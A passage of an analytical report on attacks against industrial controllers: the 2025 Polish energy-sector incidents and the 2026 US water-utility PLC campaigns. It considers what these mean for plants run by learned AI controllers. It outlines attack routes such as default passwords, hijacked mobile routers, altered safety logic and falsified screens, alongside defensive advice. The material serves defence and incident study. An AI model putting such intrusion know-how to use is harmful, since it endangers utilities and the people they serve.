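None of these plants ran a learned controller, but in several of the attacks one would have made no difference, because the intruders bypassed the controller. Boden commanded the pumps himself, and the intruders in Ukraine opened the breakers. During Stuxnet's first attack, the legitimate program kept calculating commands that never reached the valves, and commands from a far more capable policy would not have reached them either. A separate shut-off or an independent gauge would help a plant with a learned controller for the same reasons it would have helped these plants.

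The cases offer much less evidence about controllers that are still in charge but receive false readings. The pressure controllers at Natanz are the closest example, if Langner is right about the calibration. Unlike a learned policy, these controllers followed a simple rule, to open a valve above a certain pressure, so the effect of a false reading was as easy to predict as with MCAS.

Operators in Ukraine and at Oldsmar noticed something wrong because they saw a cursor move that nobody in the room was moving. They would lose this clue if software adjusted the set points all day. They would instead have to recognise that a particular change was wrong, which could be hard because a learned controller may often make unusual but correct changes, especially if its owner bought it to find savings that people had missed. A log of which program or person sent each command would help, provided that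 neither the controller nor anyone who takes it over can alter the log.

Manual operation may be the hardest safeguard to keep. Ukrainian engineers could restore power because one person on site can close a breaker in a single action. A learned policy might keep a process steady by adjusting dozens of valves together every second, which no crew could do by hand. The crew could at most bring the process to a safe stop, and might be out of practice even at that after years of automatic operation.

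## Attacks on controllers in Poland in 2025 and on water utilities in 2026

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged equipment at some 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and stopped a turbine at a heat-and-power plant. No customer lost heat or electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, covers the farms, a large heat-and-power plant and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers a second, smaller heat-and-power plant, which took more than three months to investigate.

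### The wind and solar farms

Each farm feeds the grid through a substation, usually unstaffed, where a remote terminal unit communicates with the regional grid operator. The attackers entered through a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. At every farm, this device faced the internet and required only a password to log in. CERT Polska says that companies in this industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms. The attack showed that grid operators can't assume an attacker will take over only one or two farms at a time.

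At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to the terminal units through the maker's default account and installed corrupted firmware, which made the units crash and restart in an endless loop. A signature check could have rejected that firmware, but only the newest of the four firmware versions in use had one, and nobody had switched it on. The check also had a known flaw that let attackers bypass it. The maker had fixed the flaw only in a later version, which none of the farms was running.

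The attackers also erased the software on terminal units from a second maker and disabled the converters that connect older equipment to the network. At some farms they destroyed data on the computers that ran the operator screens. They got into those computers with the default password from the original installation. Where someone had changed the password, the attackers tried and failed to guess it, and the computer was not damaged.

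The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The terminal units only relayed information and commands, and the turbines and solar panels evidently did not need them to keep running. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. According to its analysis, losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

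But a farm may be unsafe even while it keeps generating. In two cases the attackers deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and could not restart. If a short circuit had followed, those substations would have depended on whatever other protection they had. Slowik suspected that the attackers in Kyiv in 2016 wanted equipment to run without its relays, but there is no evidence that the attackers in Poland wanted this.

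The loss of contact would also have been a problem for a learned controller that balanced the grid, because it would have had to estimate the output of 30 farms without current readings. The attack had not changed their output, so an estimate based on the last readings and the weather would have been about right. If the attackers had also stopped the turbines, the same estimate would have been wrong, and the same data would have been missing in both cases.

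### The two heat-and-power plants

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity began there in March 2025. The intruders studied the industrial control systems and stole sensitive information. On 29 December they tried to spread data-destroying malware through the plant's network, but security software detected and blocked it.

The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At around 7 a.m. its steam turbine stopped, and so did the system that treats water for the plant's own use. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed that their engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage to the authorities only for information. CERT Polska already knew about the other attacks and treated the stoppage as a possible attack too. Without those other attacks, the contractors might still be blamed. At Maroochy, too, engineers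 had spent weeks looking for an installation fault.

According to the plant's staff, the attackers had put its PLCs into stop mode and set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting them or changing their programs. They had also connected to two of the drives that control motor speeds, but the investigators could not determine whether the attackers had changed anything on the drives. Staff reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the PLCs' logs. Siemens, which made the PLCs, confirmed that the logs could not be recovered.

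The repair began at about 7:30, but the intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could presumably have stopped the PLCs again. The Saudi petrochemical plant attacked with Triton had also restarted while intruders were still in its network. Staff want a stopped plant running again quickly, but restarting it before they know why it stopped may only give the attacker another chance.

The intruders got into the smaller heat-and-power plant through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. They reached this network through a hijacked mobile router at one of the wind farms. The network let any device on it contact any other, and the intruders found a controller at the plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's industrial network. The grid operator had set strict rules for how terminal units exchanged data with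 its own systems, but none for who could reach the router's settings. The intruders also tried several times to log in to the plant's own firewall but never got past it.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. It surveyed other users of such networks and found the same weakness was common in Poland. It believes similar setups are widespread abroad. The controller was not exposed to the internet, so a scan for exposed devices would not have found it.

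### Who attacked Poland

CERT Polska concluded that one group carried out the attacks described in its first report. The hijacked servers and routers the attackers used largely matched those used by a group that security companies call Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. American officials have linked that group to Russia's security service, the FSB. It was known for spying on energy companies, and these would be its first publicly described destructive attacks.

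The security firm ESET instead attributed the data-destroying malware to Sandworm with medium confidence. Western governments link Sandworm to Russian military intelligence and blame it for the attacks on Ukraine's grid. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's earlier malware but considered them too general to identify who was responsible, and it could not rule out that Sandworm took part.

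The two attributions rest on different kinds of evidence, and neither is conclusive, because two groups can use the same hijacked routers and one group can copy another's techniques. The program that destroyed data at the manufacturing company did not help identify the attacker, because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features to compare. Both candidates are Russian state groups, so the dispute is mainly about which agency gave the order.

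### Altered safety logic in the United States

In Poland the attackers mostly disabled devices, but in the United States in 2026 attackers also changed what working PLCs did. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from seven US agencies, describes attacks since at least March on local government, water and energy organisations. The agencies published it in April and expanded it on 22 July. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs reachable from the internet, then copied the PLCs' programs and altered or deleted parts of them. They also falsified the data on operator screens.

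At one victim, the FBI found that the attackers had kept the code that ran the process and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The agencies also report that changes to PLC programs disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become dangerous without alerting its operators.

A similar change to the tank's PLC program would remove the rule that stops the pump at 4.5 metres but leave ordinary filling and emptying unchanged. A physics-based detector would detect nothing until the pump failed to stop, and perhaps not even then if the attackers had also falsified the level readings. Comparing the PLC's program with a clean copy would reveal the change at any water level.

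The agencies report disrupted operations at several organisations and financial losses at some of them, but no injuries or destroyed equipment. They do not name the victim whose safety limits the attackers overrode, or say whether it was a water utility.

### Locked-out water utilities

In a second wave, water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states have reported attacks on their PLCs since 27 July, according to the FBI. Some of the attacks degraded the utilities' operations. CISA (2026) describes attackers who changed the PLCs' passwords to lock out the operators. They also changed the PLCs' network addresses, which disconnected them from the rest of the plant (WaterISAC, *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*, 2026). Some utilities had to run their systems by hand for long periods, and some told customers to boil their water.

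*Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also reports that some facilities lost pressure or flooded. In Minnesota, the attacks hit more than 30 community water systems. Officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. Utilities usually issue boil-water notices as a precaution after pressure drops, because contaminated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

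CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector that attackers had targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports this figure, but its headline counts utilities instead of systems. The number of utilities harmed is probably smaller, because one utility can have several exposed systems and a targeted system is not necessarily damaged.

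The group behind this second wave is not officially known. The National Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a report written with CISA, notes that the timing coincides with the Iranian-affiliated attacks but leaves attribution to the federal investigation. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) described Iran-linked groups as suspects. News reports often treat the two waves as one, which gives the impression that Iranian attackers rewrote the safety logic of a hundred waterworks. The table lists the episodes separately.

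| Period | What the attackers did | Reported effects | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | Replaced the programs of PLCs from one maker; at least 75 devices affected | Disruption in several sectors, including water | CyberAv3ngers, part of Iran's Revolutionary Guard |
| From March 2026 | Altered PLC programs, including safety logic, and falsified operator screens | Disruption, with financial losses at some organisations | A group affiliated with Iran, according to US agencies |
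| From late July 2026 | Locked water utilities out of their PLCs | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation | Under investigation; Iran suspected |
| Reported in August 2026 | Probed Siemens PLCs in several sectors | None reported | Not named |

The last row comes from another joint advisory, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies found that the attackers used AI to write scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, which greatly reduced the skill and time they needed. The agencies think the attackers were gathering information and testing their methods for later sabotage. The advisory lists accidents, damaged equipment and interference with emergency shutdown systems only as possible outcomes.

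### Unit 42's evidence on the attackers

*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, published on 30 November 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, traces a campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. It attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, which in late 2023 mostly replaced operator screens with political messages and has since moved on to manipulating safety controls.

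The evidence is strongest on how the attackers prepared. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that Unit 42 identified more than 65 rented servers, which CyberAv3ngers had equipped over 18 months with commercial engineering software for several makes of PLC. On one day in November 2025, nine of the servers probed 16 organisations in a coordinated sweep. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that the group expanded from one maker's equipment to several makers' between February 2025 and August 2026.

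The Unit 42 and CISA accounts of altered safety logic count as one source because, according to IntelFusions, Unit 42 cites CISA's reporting for that part. The group's servers are evidence of what it could reach and was equipped to do, but not that it changed a program at any particular plant. Similarly, the targeting of a British site does not mean that the site suffered any physical effect.

The group apparently needed no special malware. Unit 42 thinks the group probably connected with standard engineering software, so its traffic could look like an engineer's normal work and get past a network intrusion detector. To detect the attack, someone would have to ask whether anyone at the plant had planned the change.

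The same group is also suspected of attacking French supermarkets. The Hacker News reports that in October 2026 attackers manipulated poorly secured refrigeration controllers at hundreds of stores and forced the units into continuous heating and defrosting, apparently to spoil the food. Defrosting is a normal function of a refrigerator, so each command was legitimate in itself. Only a thermometer or a limit on how often a unit may defrost would have shown that something was wrong.

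### What the agencies advised

The agencies' first recommendation is to take PLCs off the public internet and let engineers connect only through a gateway that requires more than a password. They also recommend that operators change default passwords, keep tested backups offline and look for forgotten mobile modems. WaterISAC notes that contractors or suppliers may have installed modems that the utility has no record of and routine scans do not find. The FBI found that several victims had similar network setups supplied by third parties. As in Poland, an attacker can reuse one method at many sites that share a weakness.

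A private mobile network hides a PLC from strangers on the internet but doesn't protect it from a hijacked device on the same network. In its July update, the FBI lists these networks among the isolated designs that operators should consider for modems. The attackers in Poland used one to reach the heat-and-power plant. CERT Polska recommends configuring them so that connected devices cannot contact each other, and trusting them no more than the internet if the plant can't check how they are set up.

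For PLCs with a physical key switch, the FBI advises leaving the switch in the position that blocks remote changes to the program. This would probably have stopped Triton. But staff should check the program first, because turning the key also locks in any changes an attacker has already made. Backups need the same check, because a copy made after the attack would restore the altered program. The agencies advise comparing the whole running program, including the reusable modules that the main program calls, with a version known to be good.

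The NSA's advice on detecting intruders fits a conventional plant better than one with a learned controller. It recommends looking for changes outside maintenance periods, changes without a work order, and traffic that seems to come from a script rather than a person. A learned controller that adjusts set points day and night would match all three descriptions. The plant could let the controller change set points within fixed limits but never the PLC's program, so that any unplanned program change would still be suspicious.

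The FBI and its partners ask manufacturers to ship products with secure settings and not to charge extra for basic security features. The Polish terminal units show why default settings matter, since no operator with access to their signature check had turned it on. All of this is advice, and small utilities may lack the money or staff to follow it. Jones reports growing support for stricter oversight of water utilities and more funding for them.

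### Guidance for plants that use AI

On 3 December 2025, less than four weeks before the attacks in Poland, CISA and Australia's cyber security centre published guidance on AI in operational technology with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies ask operators to understand how AI can fail, use it only where the benefit justifies the added risk, set clear rules for responsibility and testing, and keep people in charge of safety.

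For plants that let AI influence control, the agencies advise that people oversee important decisions, and they think language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The plant should record what the AI receives and recommends, test it before relying on it, and have a safe way to continue without it. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI over designs that give the AI permanent access to the plant's network. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

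None of the attacked sites is known to have used AI for control, so the guidance could not have prevented these attacks directly. But several of its recommendations address problems that made past incidents worse. Better records would have helped at Maroochy and Oldsmar. Rehearsing how to operate without the automatic system would have helped the water utilities that had to run their pumps by hand. Sending data outwards would also reduce the connections an intruder could use to enter a plant, as the attackers in Poland did through the mobile network.

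Human oversight gives less protection against the falsified screens in the American attacks. If a learned controller and its human supervisor both rely on data from the same altered PLC, the supervisor will probably approve the wrong command. Supervisors need at least one reading that doesn't pass through that PLC, such as a float gauge on the tank or a camera pointed at its rim.

Keeping safety decisions away from the AI does not help if an attacker can change the device that makes them. Suppose the learned controller only proposes pump speeds, and the PLC keeps the pump off when the tank level is above 4.5 metres. This follows the guidance and protects the tank from a badly trained policy. But if an attacker removes the rule from the PLC, as someone did with the safe operating limits at the American site, the PLC no longer blocks the policy's mistakes. A separate cut-off at 4.8 metres,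 with its own sensor and no network connection, would still stop the pump.
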